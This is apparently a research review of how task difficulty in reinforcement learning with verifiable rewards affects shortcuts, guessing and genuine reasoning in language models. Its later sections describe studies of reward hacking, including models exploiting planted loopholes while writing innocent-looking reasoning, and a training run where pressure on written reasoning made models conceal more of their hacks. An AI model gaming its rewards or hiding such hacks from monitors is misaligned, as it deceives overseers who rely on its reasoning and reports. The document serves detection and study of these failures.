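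Models trained with hints that were right at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong hint. When the training hints were right 10% or 25% of the time, changing them had almost no effect. A random pick is also right 25% of the time, so following a hint that is right that often is no better than guessing. This fits the idea that a shortcut has to outperform the alternatives, although the experiment varied how often the hints were right, not how difficult the arithmetic was.

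The Price equation accounted closely for the changes in these runs, but using it requires the model's probabilities before and after an update. Soubki and colleagues describe it as a way to attribute changes that training has already produced, not to forecast a whole run.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Apollo Research, 2026) introduced a related framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, which quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Apollo, an AI safety organisation, developed it mainly to find out why misaligned traits spread. Developers who filter tasks for difficulty face the same question about shortcuts. Reward precision measures the share of rewards that go to shortcuts, but developers also need to know whether those rewards make shortcuts more common.

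### Where the calculation can fail

When a task is harder to solve, its answer is often harder to guess too, although the precision formula treats s and g as independent. A hard problem may require a long algebraic expression where an easy one requires a small whole number. Partial progress can also make guessing easier. A model that gets most of the way through a problem may have narrowed the answer to even numbers below 100, and it loses such clues as problems move further beyond its ability. In both cases g falls along with s, so precision may not fall.

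A wrong answer key has the opposite effect, because s is then zero and every reward is a false positive. Tasks with wrong keys tend to have low pass rates, so precision among the hardest tasks could be lower than the formula gives for any given g.

The formula also treats s and g as fixed, although training changes both. If both start at 2%, shortcuts account for half of the rewards at first. If the model then learns to solve a task and s alone rises to 50%, the shortcuts' share falls to 2%, and the early false positives may do little lasting harm. If the model instead learns which answers are common and g alone rises to 20%, the shortcuts' share rises to 91%.

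Whether harder tasks encourage shortcuts may depend on whether the model gets better at shortcuts or at genuine problem-solving faster. According to a comment on *Physics of RL*, a LessWrong forum post about toy models, training might favour some motivations because they can improve their reward more quickly than others. The same could be true of shortcuts, since learning that many answers are 0 or 1 is probably easier than learning a new method of proof.

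A model's initial behavior may also matter. Geodesic's *Toy Models of Initialisation Effects on RL Dynamics* uses a simple simulation to illustrate "rich-get-richer" dynamics, in which an early lead tends to grow. If a model often guesses at the start, training has many guesses to reinforce, but it can't reinforce a shortcut that never appears in a rollout.

*Select and Improve* (2026) found that reinforcement learning can lead a model to use different strategies for different problems, drawing on strategies it saw in its original training data. It also found that choosing among strategies sometimes improves performance more than getting better at them does. A model might therefore learn to reason on tasks where reasoning helps and guess on tasks where it doesn't, and an average over all tasks wouldn't show this.

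Finally, the pass rate alone is not enough to work out the formula's two unknowns, s and g. A model could have a pass rate of 10% whether it earned its rewards by solving the task, by luck, or by any mixture of the two. Separating s from g requires examining the rollouts.

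## How can one tell whether a trained model reasoned its way to the answer?

Accuracy has the same weakness as the pass rate, because it counts both the answers a model worked out and those it reached by a shortcut. If accuracy rises from 40% to 60%, the model may have learned to solve more problems, guess better or recall more answers, or it may just be attempting more questions. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, compared versions of a 32-billion-parameter model on factual questions. The original version left 2,492 questions unanswered, while the version trained by reinforcement learning left only 63. On the questions that both attempted, each was right about 17% of the time. Counting only correct answers would therefore make the extra attempts look like extra knowledge.

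"Reasoned its way to the answer" can mean that the written reasoning caused the answer, so that different reasoning would have produced a different answer. It can also mean that the model used a method that works on new problems, whether or not it wrote the method down. A model that multiplies 3 by 4 internally and then writes a paragraph about it has a sound method, but the paragraph didn't affect the answer. A model that simplifies 16/64 to 1/4 by writing that it crosses out the sixes depends on what it wrote, but its method fails on 26/61. Researchers can test whether the text affected the answer by cutting the reasoning short, but they need new problems to test whether the method generalises.

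### Causal importance and sufficiency

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, introduced two measures of written reasoning. The first, causal importance of reasoning, shows how much the answer depends on the text before it. The researchers take a finished response whose reasoning is T tokens long, cut the reasoning off after the first k tokens and force the model to answer at that point. They record p_k, the probability that the model now gives to the answer it eventually chose. They do this for every k and compare each result with p_T, the probability after the full reasoning:

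causal importance = average over k of JS(p_k, p_T)

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. With base-2 logarithms, it runs from 0 to 1. Suppose the model gives its eventual answer a probability of 10% throughout the first half of the reasoning and 90% throughout the second half. The divergence is 0.53 in the first half and 0 in the second, so causal importance is about 0.27. If the probability had been 90% from the first token, causal importance would be 0 because the reasoning would not have changed the probability.

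The second measure, sufficiency of reasoning, tests whether a reader could reach the answer from the reasoning alone. The researchers delete the answer wherever it appears word for word in the reasoning. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, then follows the remaining reasoning to an answer, once with the original question and once without it. The response scores 1 if the two answers agree and 0 if they don't. Reasoning that only says "rotate the matrix, then crop it" should score 0, since nobody can do this without seeing the matrix. The choice of reader model seems to matter little, because scores from GPT-4.1-mini correlated at 0.97 with those from GPT-4o-mini.

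Neither measure checks whether the reasoning is valid. Yu and colleagues call sufficiency permissive because a response can score 1 with steps missing. Causal importance can even be high for a pure guess. If a model rambles for a page, writes a random number in the last line and copies it into the answer box, the answer was improbable until the last line, and causal importance comes out near its maximum. (Sufficiency would probably catch this case, since the rambling leads nowhere once the number is gone.)

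A model whose written reasoning has little effect on its answer hasn't necessarily taken a shortcut, because it may have solved the problem properly before writing anything. This should become more common as models improve. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki, 2026) reports that models that predict text better before any reinforcement learning also reason better without writing, as do models with certain architectural changes.

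### What happened on 40 checkable tasks

Yu and colleagues applied both measures before and after RLVR on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of puzzle and problem generators. The tasks included counting bits, solving small sudokus, finding shortest paths and simplifying fractions. The researchers trained a separate model on each task with GRPO, using 20,000 examples, eight rollouts per question and at most 1,024 tokens of reasoning. Their main results come from Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model that could already follow instructions but had not gone through RLVR.

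Causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks, and it ended below 0.1 on 18 tasks. Sufficiency fell on 17 tasks. Tasks that started low on either measure rarely improved. On a task that requires a series of matrix operations, accuracy rose while the reasoning shrank to a vague plan with no intermediate matrices. In an extreme case, a Llama model of similar size was trained on futoshiki, a number puzzle. By the end of training, its entire reasoning was "reasoning process here", the placeholder text from its instructions.

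To test whether the reasoning helped, the researchers repeated the training with models that had to answer immediately. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, the models without reasoning did better by about 5 percentage points on average. On tasks where at least one measure had ended high, the models trained with reasoning did better by 18 points. This experiment is the best evidence that low scores indicate reasoning that doesn't help, because it doesn't depend on forcing answers from half-finished text.

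These tasks had, in effect, passed both kinds of filter. A program scores every ReasoningGym answer by rule. Yu and colleagues chose tasks that Qwen2.5-3B sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong, leaving out one that it already solved 80% of the time. They also preferred tasks with many possible answers over yes-or-no tasks. So exact checking and intermediate difficulty were not enough to make the model use its written reasoning. We can't tell from this experiment whether the filters helped, because it had no unfiltered tasks for comparison. The researchers also selected whole types of task, while a developer would usually filter individual questions and might test whether the answers can be guessed.

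Causal importance and sufficiency both rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy gained more than 50 percentage points. Sufficiency fell on most tasks with smaller gains. The cutoff isn't sharp, because on the hardest level of MATH, a collection of competition problems, accuracy rose by 45 points, from 11% to 56%, while causal importance rose from 0.23 to 0.51 and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42. Yu and colleagues suggest that RLVR improves the reasoning when success seems to require better intermediate steps. That favours choosing harder tasks, but on this account the task must need written steps, and a low pass rate doesn't guarantee that. The model learned to skip the steps on the matrix task even though the task was hard for it.

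The MATH result also shows that the two measures are weak evidence of valid reasoning. Yu and colleagues print a solution from the trained model as an example of its clearer, more detailed reasoning. The problem asks for the area of the region where y ≥ |x| and y ≤ −|x| + 3. This region is a square with corners at (0, 0), (1.5, 1.5), (0, 3) and (−1.5, 1.5) and an area of 4.5. The model describes a triangle with corners at (−3, 3), (3, 3) and (1.5, 1.5), whose area also happens to be 4.5. A verifier that checks only the answer would reward this solution, and a reader could follow it to the right number.

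### Two remedies

Yu and colleagues first tried training the model on examples of reasoning before RLVR. For eight tasks on which both measures had ended near zero, they had a stronger model, o3-mini, write step-by-step solutions. They trained the smaller model to imitate the reasoning in these solutions but not the final answers, then ran RLVR as before.

| Solutions imitated before RLVR | Causal importance after RLVR | Sufficiency after RLVR |
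|---|---|---|
| none | about 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | about 0.4 | about 0.65 |
| 512 | about 0.4 | about 0.75 |

Final accuracy also rose, from about 30% with no examples to between 50% and 63% with them. This suggests that the model had been skipping the steps partly because it couldn't write useful ones. Reinforcement learning can't reward a model for writing out an intermediate matrix if the model never does so.

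The other remedy adds a rollout's causal importance or sufficiency score to the usual reward of 1 or 0 for its answer. Rewarding either measure generally raised both, and accuracy stayed about the same as with ordinary RLVR. A model could cheat on sufficiency by copying the question into its reasoning, so the researchers also scored the responses after removing any paraphrase of the question, and the gains remained. A model that knows the answer at the start could also raise its causal importance score by writing in a way that hides the answer until the end, but the researchers did not test for this.

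*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a related method that rewards reasoning for carrying information about the model's own output. It needs no answer key or second model to judge the text. In tests on ordinary models, it made the reasoning more relevant to the final answer.

### Truncation as a detector of hidden reward hacking

Cutting a model's reasoning short can also reveal that it is exploiting a loophole while writing an innocent-looking solution. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) assumes that a model will exploit a loophole when that is easier than solving the task. A model that exploits one should therefore be able to get the reward after very little of its reasoning.

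Their method, TRACE, cuts the reasoning at several points, from near the beginning to the end, and makes the model answer at each. For mathematics problems, the researchers sample five answers at each point and record the share that earn the reward. They plot this share against the percentage of the reasoning given to the model, and the area under the curve is the TRACE score. A model that earns the reward from the start scores close to 1, while one that needs nearly all of its reasoning scores close to 0. Because TRACE tracks the reward rather than the probability of one particular answer, as causal importance does, it still works when a loophole lets many different answers pass.

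To test it, Wang and colleagues built loopholes into the training tasks. In one version, the correct answer appeared in front of each problem, disguised as a problem number. For example, a question about triangles in a cube began with "24." In another, the verifier accepted any negative number, and models learned to reason as usual and then put a minus sign in front of the result. The researchers kept only hard mathematics problems so that the models would find and use the loopholes. That choice fits the argument that hard tasks make shortcuts comparatively attractive.

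The researchers counted a response as hacked if it earned the reward only because of the loophole, which they checked by planting a wrong number or using a corrected verifier. TRACE flagged a response if its score was above the starting model's average. For comparison, a much larger language model read the full reasoning and judged whether it showed cheating. F1, the measure used for both detectors, is 1 when a detector flags every hacked response and nothing else. In mathematics with the disguised answers, TRACE's F1 came close to 1, while the larger model's levelled off near 0.7. In programming, TRACE's F1 was about 0.6 and the larger model's was less than 0.1, because the trained models wrote plausible justifications for solutions they had copied.

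Wang and colleagues also varied how hard the loophole was to use by replacing the leaked answer with a calculation of one to three steps, such as 3 × 3 + 3 for 12. Models took longer to learn the more complicated versions, but all eventually earned nearly full reward. The reader spotted the more complicated versions more easily, since a model that has to do a calculation tends to write it down.

TRACE measures effort, so it will miss a shortcut that takes a lot of text. For example, a model that checks a dozen small cases and assumes the pattern holds for all numbers may need most of its reasoning to reach the answer. TRACE can also give false positives on easy problems, where a model may reach the answer early and keep writing. Wang and colleagues say the method suits tasks that need written exploration, not ones a model can solve in one step or guess from the context. When they trained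 models on multiple-choice questions and puzzles with a closed set of answers, the models relied less on their reasoning, probably because they were guessing among the candidates.

A difficulty filter therefore makes this kind of test more informative, because an early correct answer means little on an easy problem but is suspicious on one that the model could rarely solve before training. However, TRACE compares the trained model with the starting model, so if the starting model already exploits hints, the threshold will be too high and TRACE will miss later hacking. The test also requires the model to produce some reasoning that can be cut short. One small model in the programming experiments learned to skip the reasoning entirely, and neither detector could assess it.

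### Scoring the reasoning as well as the answer

A more direct approach is to read the solution and count it only if the steps are valid. Wen and colleagues proposed a score of this kind in 2025, called CoT-pass@k (CoT stands for chain of thought, or written reasoning). The ordinary score, pass@k, counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts gives the right answer. CoT-pass@k requires at least one attempt with both the right answer and valid reasoning.

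The difference is largest when k is large. Suppose a model can't solve a problem but guesses the answer 2% of the time. With 64 attempts, it has a 73% chance of being right at least once, which is enough for pass@64 to count the problem as solved. This affects the dispute over whether RLVR teaches models anything new or only makes them better at choosing among solutions they could already produce. Tu and colleagues report that the gap between trained and untrained models often shrinks when both get the same number of attempts, which supports the second view. They also report that scores like CoT-pass@k often show larger gains from RLVR than answer-only scores do. Lucky guesses by the untrained models could explain part of that difference.

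CoT-pass@k can rise even when shortcuts remain just as common among rewarded answers. If accuracy goes from 40% to 60% and 30% of correct answers still rest on flawed reasoning, roughly as in Ding and colleagues' training run, the share of rollouts with both a correct answer and valid reasoning rises from 28% to 42%, but reward precision stays at 70%.

Scoring the reasoning also requires a judge, usually another language model. Tu and colleagues warn that small changes to a judge's setup can shift scores by as much as the improvements researchers report. They add that a chain of reasoning may not match what happens inside the model. A model that remembers an answer and writes a correct derivation for it will pass, even though cutting the derivation short would show that the model didn't need it.

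### Ruling out memorised answers

A model can appear to have learned to reason when it is only retrieving memorised answers. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, tested for this by giving models only the beginning of a benchmark problem. Given just the words "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B produced the rest of the question, which is about whether 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, and then the correct answer, 7.

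Given only the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a widely used set of 500 competition problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the remaining text exactly in 54.6% of cases and gave the right answer in 53.6%. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a newer benchmark, LiveMathBench, the Qwen model completed none of the problems and answered 2% correctly, about the same as Llama. This sharp drop makes it very likely that the Qwen model had seen much of MATH-500 in its original training data.

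The result of this test depends on how much of the problem the model is given. Given 80% of each problem from AIME 2025, Llama completed 10% of the problems exactly and Qwen2.5-Math-7B about 17%, but given only 60%, neither completed any. A model can predict a short ending even if it has never seen the problem. The test can also miss memorisation, for example if a model has seen a paraphrase or remembers the answer but not the exact wording.

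Wu and colleagues used this finding to reinterpret a 2025 report by Shao and colleagues that Qwen models improved at mathematics when trained with random rewards. Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment, giving each rollout a reward of 1 with 50% probability, regardless of its content. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose noticeably for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but not for a Llama model. The Qwen model's accuracy also rose when they rewarded answers that matched a common wrong answer. Random rewards carry no information about which answers are right, so the model can't have learned any mathematics from them.

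Much of the apparent improvement only restored the accuracy that the Qwen model lost when questions came in a chat format it hadn't seen in its original training. Wu and colleagues attribute the rest to memorisation. To test this, they trained the model on problems that no model could have seen, randomly generated arithmetic expressions with answers such as 8586.00036544592. Correct rewards steadily improved its accuracy. Random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly damaged the model's ability.

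This is good evidence that these models' gains on MATH-500 can't be assumed to show better reasoning. It is weaker evidence that memorisation fully explains the gains, because long arithmetic differs from competition problems in other ways. A competition problem can often be solved by several methods, so a model might improve by trying a different one first, while an arithmetic expression leaves much less choice of method.

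Testing a model on new problems is the best available way to tell whether its method generalises, but a shortcut can work on a whole family of problems. For example, a model that has learned that most answers in a collection are small whole numbers will do well on new problems from the same generator. A stronger test changes the problem but keeps the underlying task. Wang and colleagues did this by planting a wrong hint. Another way is isomorphic perturbation, which rewrites a puzzle in a logically equivalent form.

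### When training changes the written reasoning

Any test that relies on a model's written reasoning becomes less reliable if training has pushed the model to make that reasoning look good. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes an example from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Google analysed a small training run, not part of any production model, that put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning.

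During training, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. Someone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the model was hacking less. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run with the reasoning hidden, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before, so the pressure on the reasoning probably made the model less likely to mention them.

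A model can also start hiding its hacks when the reward doesn't target its reasoning. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports this in training runs that penalized drift from the starting model, as GRPO normally does. The models learned to hack but wrote reasoning about genuinely solving the problem. The penalty may keep the reasoning close to what the starting model would have written, an ordinary attempt at a solution, while the reward changes the final answer.

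A model should find it harder to cheat a truncation test than to fool a reader, because the test depends on what the model can answer, not on how the text sounds. But Wang and colleagues expect the test to fail in the same way if developers use it as a penalty, since the model could learn to hack only after writing out its full reasoning. They left that experiment to later work. Until someone runs it, it is safer to keep at least one of these tests out of the reward and use it only to check the trained model.

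## Does training on harder tasks produce better reasoning?

Training on problems that a model sometimes solves usually raises its accuracy more than training on problems it never solves. Most experiments that vary difficulty count only right answers, which makes it hard to tell whether the extra accuracy comes from better reasoning. The most detailed study of difficulty, *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs*, also examines individual training runs and the model's internal activity.

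### Sorting problems by eight attempts

The researchers had each model try each problem in the MATH training set eight times. They called a problem easy if the model solved it every time, hard if it never did, and medium otherwise. They then trained the model on different groups of these problems with the same algorithm and verifier, and averaged its accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks.

| Training problems | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct |
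|---|---|---|---|
| none (untrained) | 30.9 | 36.1 | 21.3 |
| solved every time | 33.6 | 43.0 | 20.8 |
| solved at least once | 38.1 | 47.6 | 21.3 |
| never solved | 31.9 | 35.5 | 19.7 |
| all | 37.6 | 46.7 | 20.8 |

The third row appears to combine the easy and medium problems, since the researchers also use "medium" for any problem solved at least once. They report that training on the easy and medium problems together worked better than training on the full dataset. The two Qwen models improved little or not at all when trained on problems they had never solved. The DeepSeek model didn't improve after training on any of the sets, so its results are weak evidence about the effect of difficulty.

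Training without the hard problems gave a small advantage over the full dataset, 0.5 points on the five-benchmark average for the smaller Qwen model and 1.0 for the larger. Each model solved one more AIME problem, which alone adds 0.67 points to the average. This is good evidence that dropping the hard problems does no harm, but weak evidence that it helps.

The larger Qwen model also did worse when it trained on problems it had failed more times. Its average was 42.0% after training on problems it had failed once, 39.2% on those it had failed twice, 37.7% on those it had failed four times and 35.5% on those it had failed eight times. Shortcuts could explain this, but so could a lack of training signal, because a problem the model almost never solves mostly produces zero-variance groups.

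### Keeping the middle range during training

Bae and colleagues compared several ranges of pass rates for their filter, which discards groups during training. Their 3-billion-parameter model averaged 26.3% without a filter and 27.3% when the filter dropped only zero-variance groups. It reached 30.1% when the filter kept pass rates between 0.3 and 0.7, and 29.9% with the narrower range of 0.4 to 0.6. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the 0.3–0.7 range raised the average from 39.6% to 41.8%, a gain of 2.2 points. (The 4.5-point gain that they highlight for this model counts from its accuracy before any reinforcement learning.)

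Filters that removed only the easy tasks or only the hard ones did worse than no filter. The smaller model averaged 25.8% when the filter dropped only tasks with pass rates of 0.6 or more, and 23.8% when it dropped only those at 0.4 or below. Bae and colleagues argue that a balanced range lets the model learn from both successes and failures. Some of the difference may be noise, because dropping only the groups in which every rollout failed lowered the score by 1.4 points, even though those groups offer little to learn from.

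Tasks of middling difficulty also become scarcer as the model improves. *D²Evo* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of such tasks in two mathematics datasets fell sharply after one pass of training. Its method repeatedly selects these tasks and trains a model to write similar ones. For a 4-billion-parameter model, it found about 1,000 suitable problems in a pool of 7,000 in the first round, 300 in the second and 100 in the third. The final model averaged 51.4% on seven benchmarks, compared with 49.3% after ordinary training on 19,000 problems. The gain can't be attributed to difficulty alone, because the method also adds the generated questions and uses a stronger model to check their answers.

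### Training on one task at a time

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* isolates the effects of individual problems by training the 1.5-billion-parameter model on copies of a single problem, in separate runs for ten easy, ten medium and ten hard problems. Average accuracy was 31.1% before training, 35.1% after training on an easy problem, 35.5% after a medium one and 32.61% after a hard one. All 20 easy and medium runs improved accuracy. The hard runs ranged from 26.0% to 39.8% and included both the worst and the best of the 30 results.

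The problem used in the best hard run probably wasn't hard, because the model earned a reward of 0.43 on it at the start of training. The model's eight earlier failures on it may have been bad luck. Without this run, the average for the hard runs is 31.8%, close to the untrained model's. On three other hard problems, the model never earned a reward and its accuracy barely changed. On the remaining six, it ended with a training reward of at least 0.98, but its benchmark average rose in only four runs and fell in two.

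The training reward is therefore a poor indicator of whether a hard problem has helped. Drift from the original model may be a better warning sign. The researchers plotted one run from each difficulty group, and the model earned a high reward on the hard problem only after drifting much further than in the other runs.

One harmful run used the geometry problem that the model had answered with only a boxed 40, which the verifier rewarded. GRPO already gives a large advantage to the only successful rollout in a group. The version used here also averages over the tokens in each rollout, so it reinforces each token of a very short success more strongly than each token of a long one.

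Over 58 training steps, the model's average response shrank from 511 tokens to 46, with most of the decline in the first 20 steps. Accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 65.0% to 48.4%, and accuracy on AMC, another set of competition problems, fell from 39.8% to 25.3%. Responses became shorter before accuracy dropped, so the researchers recommend monitoring length during training. The run is direct evidence that rewarding a habit on one hard problem can worsen performance on others. In ordinary training, though, the model would see many other problems, and answering without showing its reasoning would not earn a reward on most of them.

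Training on a single problem can also appear to help a great deal. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) used one problem to raise the same 1.5-billion-parameter model's score on MATH-500 from 36.0% to 73.6%. All but two of the problems they tried brought a gain of at least 30 points, and the model seldom earned a reward on those two.

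One of their most effective training problems asks for the speed of the wind on a sail. The last step is to take the cube root of 2048, which is about 12.70, but the answer key says 12.8. Before training, the model answered 12.7 or 12.70 in 58% of its attempts and 12.8 in only 6%. The problem looks very hard if only exact matches with the key count as correct, but the model could already do nearly all of it.

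These gains exaggerate any improvement in reasoning. The same untrained model that scored 36% on MATH-500 scored about 65% in the difficulty study, so much of the apparent gain probably reflects how the researchers prompted the model or extracted its answers. Wang, Yang and colleagues themselves attribute much of the improvement from training on some problems to better formatting. The one-task runs in the difficulty study show a similar pattern on MinervaMath, a benchmark of technical problems. The model's score rose from 16% to 22–27% in every run that earned a reward, even the one with the lowest overall accuracy, but reached only 17–18% in the three runs that earned none.

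A model can also show signs of instability in training and still do well on new problems. In the runs by Wang, Yang and colleagues, training accuracy approached 100% within 100 steps, but test accuracy kept improving for more than 1,000 steps. The model's reasoning on the training problem eventually became multilingual gibberish, while its answers to test problems remained readable and accurate.

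### What changed inside the model

A model represents each token as a long list of numbers. A sparse autoencoder turns this list into a much longer one, whose entries are called features, and only a few of them are active for each token. Researchers interpret a feature by looking at the text on which it is active.

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* compares models trained on easy, medium and hard problems using the same 24,576 features. These features come from an extractor that was trained on the final model from the full-data run and encourages some features to stay stable across neighbouring tokens. A feature scores high if it is much more active on words associated with reasoning than on other words.

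Training on medium problems strengthened the most reasoning features and weakened relatively few. Training on hard problems weakened the most, but 35 features grew only under hard training, compared with five only under easy training and four only under medium. Some of the 35 promote words such as "implies", "conclude" and "assume", which the researchers associate with advanced proofs. They consider most of the others statistical artefacts. In the one-task runs, hard training also strengthened features that respond to "therefore", "so" and "is", and the researchers interpret this change as verbose filler.

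The feature analysis is hard to use as evidence about reasoning because the score would count a word like "therefore" even when a model writes it between two steps that don't follow from each other. The autoencoder also learned its features from the model trained on all the problems, so it may miss some of what training on hard problems changed.

The researchers tested whether the features were useful by using them in training, both to decide which tokens to emphasise and to rank rollouts that had all earned the same reward. The resulting model averaged 38.4%, compared with 36.7% for ordinary training on the full dataset. Most of the difference came from solving two more AIME problems. The researchers warn that rewarding these features without a verifier could encourage text that only resembles reasoning.

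### Rewriting hard problems backwards

The researchers also tried reversing hard problems instead of discarding them. They replaced one number in a problem with an unknown, z, supplied the original answer, and asked the model to find z.

In one example, a and b are the roots of x² − mx + 2 = 0, while a + 1/b and b + 1/a are the roots of x² − px + q = 0. The original question asks for q, which is the product of the second pair of roots, ab + 2 + 1/(ab). Since ab is 2, q is 9/2. The rewritten version replaces the 2 in the first equation with z, states that q is 9/2, and asks for z.

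The 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 36.9% after training on the rewritten problems, compared with 31.9% after training on the original hard problems and about 37% after training on the full dataset. Rewriting therefore recovered most of the benefit of the full dataset from problems that had seemed nearly useless. Part of the gain may come from having more questions, since a problem with several numbers produces several rewrites.

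Rewriting can also make a task easier to guess or harder to check. Here the answer changes from 9/2 to 2, and two other rewrites of the same problem have the answer 1. Solving z + 2 + 1/z = 9/2 gives z = 2 and z = 1/2, but the answer key lists only 2. A verifier that follows the key would reward a guess of 2 and reject a correct derivation of 1/2. The experiment measured accuracy on ordinary benchmarks and did not check whether the rewarded solutions to the rewritten problems were valid.

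### Hard tasks that stay unlearned

A model can fail to learn to solve a hard task even if it occasionally answers correctly. Chen, He and Zhao (2026), in *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, studied problems that models solved in less than 10% of attempts before training. They called a problem unlearnable if the model earned some reward on it during training but still solved it less than 10% of the time at the end. To reduce noise, they trained each model three times and counted only problems that met the definition every time.

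Across three models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, 17–30% of the hard problems were unlearnable and 14–32% were learnable. For another 24–47%, the model received no reward in at least one run.

A shortage of successes doesn't seem to explain why the model fails to learn these problems. Chen and colleagues ensured that each group of rollouts contained one success and seven failures, reusing earlier successes where necessary, but the gap between learnable and unlearnable problems remained. It also remained when they increased the group size to 64, loosened the limits on each update, or had the model imitate correct solutions from a larger model. Training on easier problems first didn't help either. The model learned to solve subproblems that GPT-5 had written for it, but it still couldn't solve the originals.

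They then calculated how a correct rollout on each problem would change the model's weights. Correct rollouts on easy problems pushed the weights in similar directions, but those on unlearnable problems pushed them in directions unlike those for other problems, including other unlearnable ones, so learning from the rest of the dataset offered little help with them. The directions were more similar in models that had gone through mid-training, an extra stage of training (here on 20 billion tokens) before reinforcement learning. The researchers didn't test whether this made the unlearnable problems learnable.

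The correct answers to unlearnable problems also tended to rest on worse reasoning. GPT-5-mini scored the reasoning behind correct answers lower on unlearnable problems than on learnable ones, and the gap widened during training. One unlearnable problem is to find the volume of the region where |x + y + z| + |x + y − z| ≤ 8 and no coordinate is negative. The model treats the region as a flat square, gives it corners with negative coordinates, calculates an area of 256, and multiplies by 1/8 to get 32, which is the correct volume.

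These false positives didn't spread as the boxed 40 did, possibly because mistakes like the flat square don't work reliably, even on the same problem. Repetition probably matters too, since a one-task run fills every batch with the same problem, while ordinary training repeats it only occasionally. When Chen and colleagues trained for longer, the reward on some unlearnable problems suddenly jumped, but accuracy on separate validation problems fell. The model may have learned the answers without learning to solve the problems, so a late jump in reward on hard tasks deserves suspicion.

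### Why some researchers favour hard examples

Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025), in *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, seemingly reached the opposite conclusion. They asked which tenth of a dataset a developer should pay people to annotate if it could afford only a tenth. They measured pass rates on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, with five attempts per problem, and trained three models on different subsets. The table shows the resulting accuracy gains in percentage points.

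| Subset | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-14B | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| easiest tenth | 3.5 | 8.3 | 14.9 |
| middle tenth | 26.7 | 24.3 | 28.5 |
| random tenth | 29.5 | 34.9 | 36.2 |
| hardest tenth | 34.2 | 39.4 | 37.3 |

The hardest tenth was the best choice for all three models, though it beat a random tenth by only 1 to 5 points. Pikus and colleagues attribute its advantage to how often the rollouts in a group earned different rewards, which happened in 30–40% of training steps on the hardest problems but only 4–8% on the easiest. Their hardest problems therefore gave the models plenty of successes to learn from, unlike most of the problems that models had failed eight times in the difficulty study. Both results fit the idea that models learn most from tasks on which they sometimes succeed and sometimes fail, which may well be the hardest tasks in a collection of easy problems.

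Some of their hard problems may also have seemed hard only because of how the researchers tested the models. Llama-3.1-8B gained about 40 points after training on its hardest GSM8K problems, so it must have started below 60%, but Zhang and colleagues measured about 84% for Llama-3.1-8B before training. The prompt, the length limit or how answers were extracted could explain the difference. If so, training on failures would partly teach the model to answer in the expected form.

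Pikus and colleagues also report that only training on the hardest subset improved results on a much harder test, the first half of AIME 2025. Given eight attempts per question, the 4-billion-parameter model solved six of the 15 questions (40.0%), up from five (33.3%).

How hard a problem appears can depend on the length limit for solutions. When *MagicBeanStalk* (2026) raised the limit for gpt-oss-120b from 16,000 to 64,000 tokens, the share of hard problems fell from 33.1% to 10.6%. The difficulty study allowed only 3,072 tokens, so some of its hard problems may simply have needed longer solutions. Apparent difficulty also depends on model size, since a problem that a 1.5-billion-parameter model never solves may be only moderately hard for a larger one.

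### What longer training gains and loses

The value of hard tasks can also depend on how long training lasts. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues first studied this with a small image-recognition network in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026). During its initial training, the network saw some kinds of image much more often than others, and the rare kinds were its hard tasks. Reinforcement learning on these tasks at first increased the share of images that the network classified correctly at least once in several attempts. With longer training, that share fell as the network forgot the common kinds.

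Nguyen and colleagues found a similar trade-off in language models. Training on a mixture of problems mainly improved performance on easy ones. Training on hard problems improved overall performance modestly but did the most to extend the range of problems the model could solve. Prolonged training on hard problems, however, made the model worse at easy ones. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning changes a model's existing internal representations only slowly, so the model first improves on tasks for which those representations are already suited.

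This may explain why researchers disagree about whether RLVR expands a model's abilities. Gains on hard tasks are clear when the subject is unfamiliar, because the model has little skill to lose. Many models already do well in mathematics, so losses on easier problems can hide the gains there.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracks gains and losses separately. With training, a model became able to solve some problems it had previously failed in all 256 attempts, but it lost the ability to solve others. As training continued, it also lost the ability to solve some of the problems it had newly learned to solve. An overall score can therefore fall even though the model has learned to solve new problems.

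With 256 attempts, however, a new success may be a lucky guess, since a model with even a 0.2% chance of guessing right on each attempt has about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once. A shortcut that becomes slightly more common during training could therefore make many problems look newly solvable.

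## What gets past an automatic verifier?

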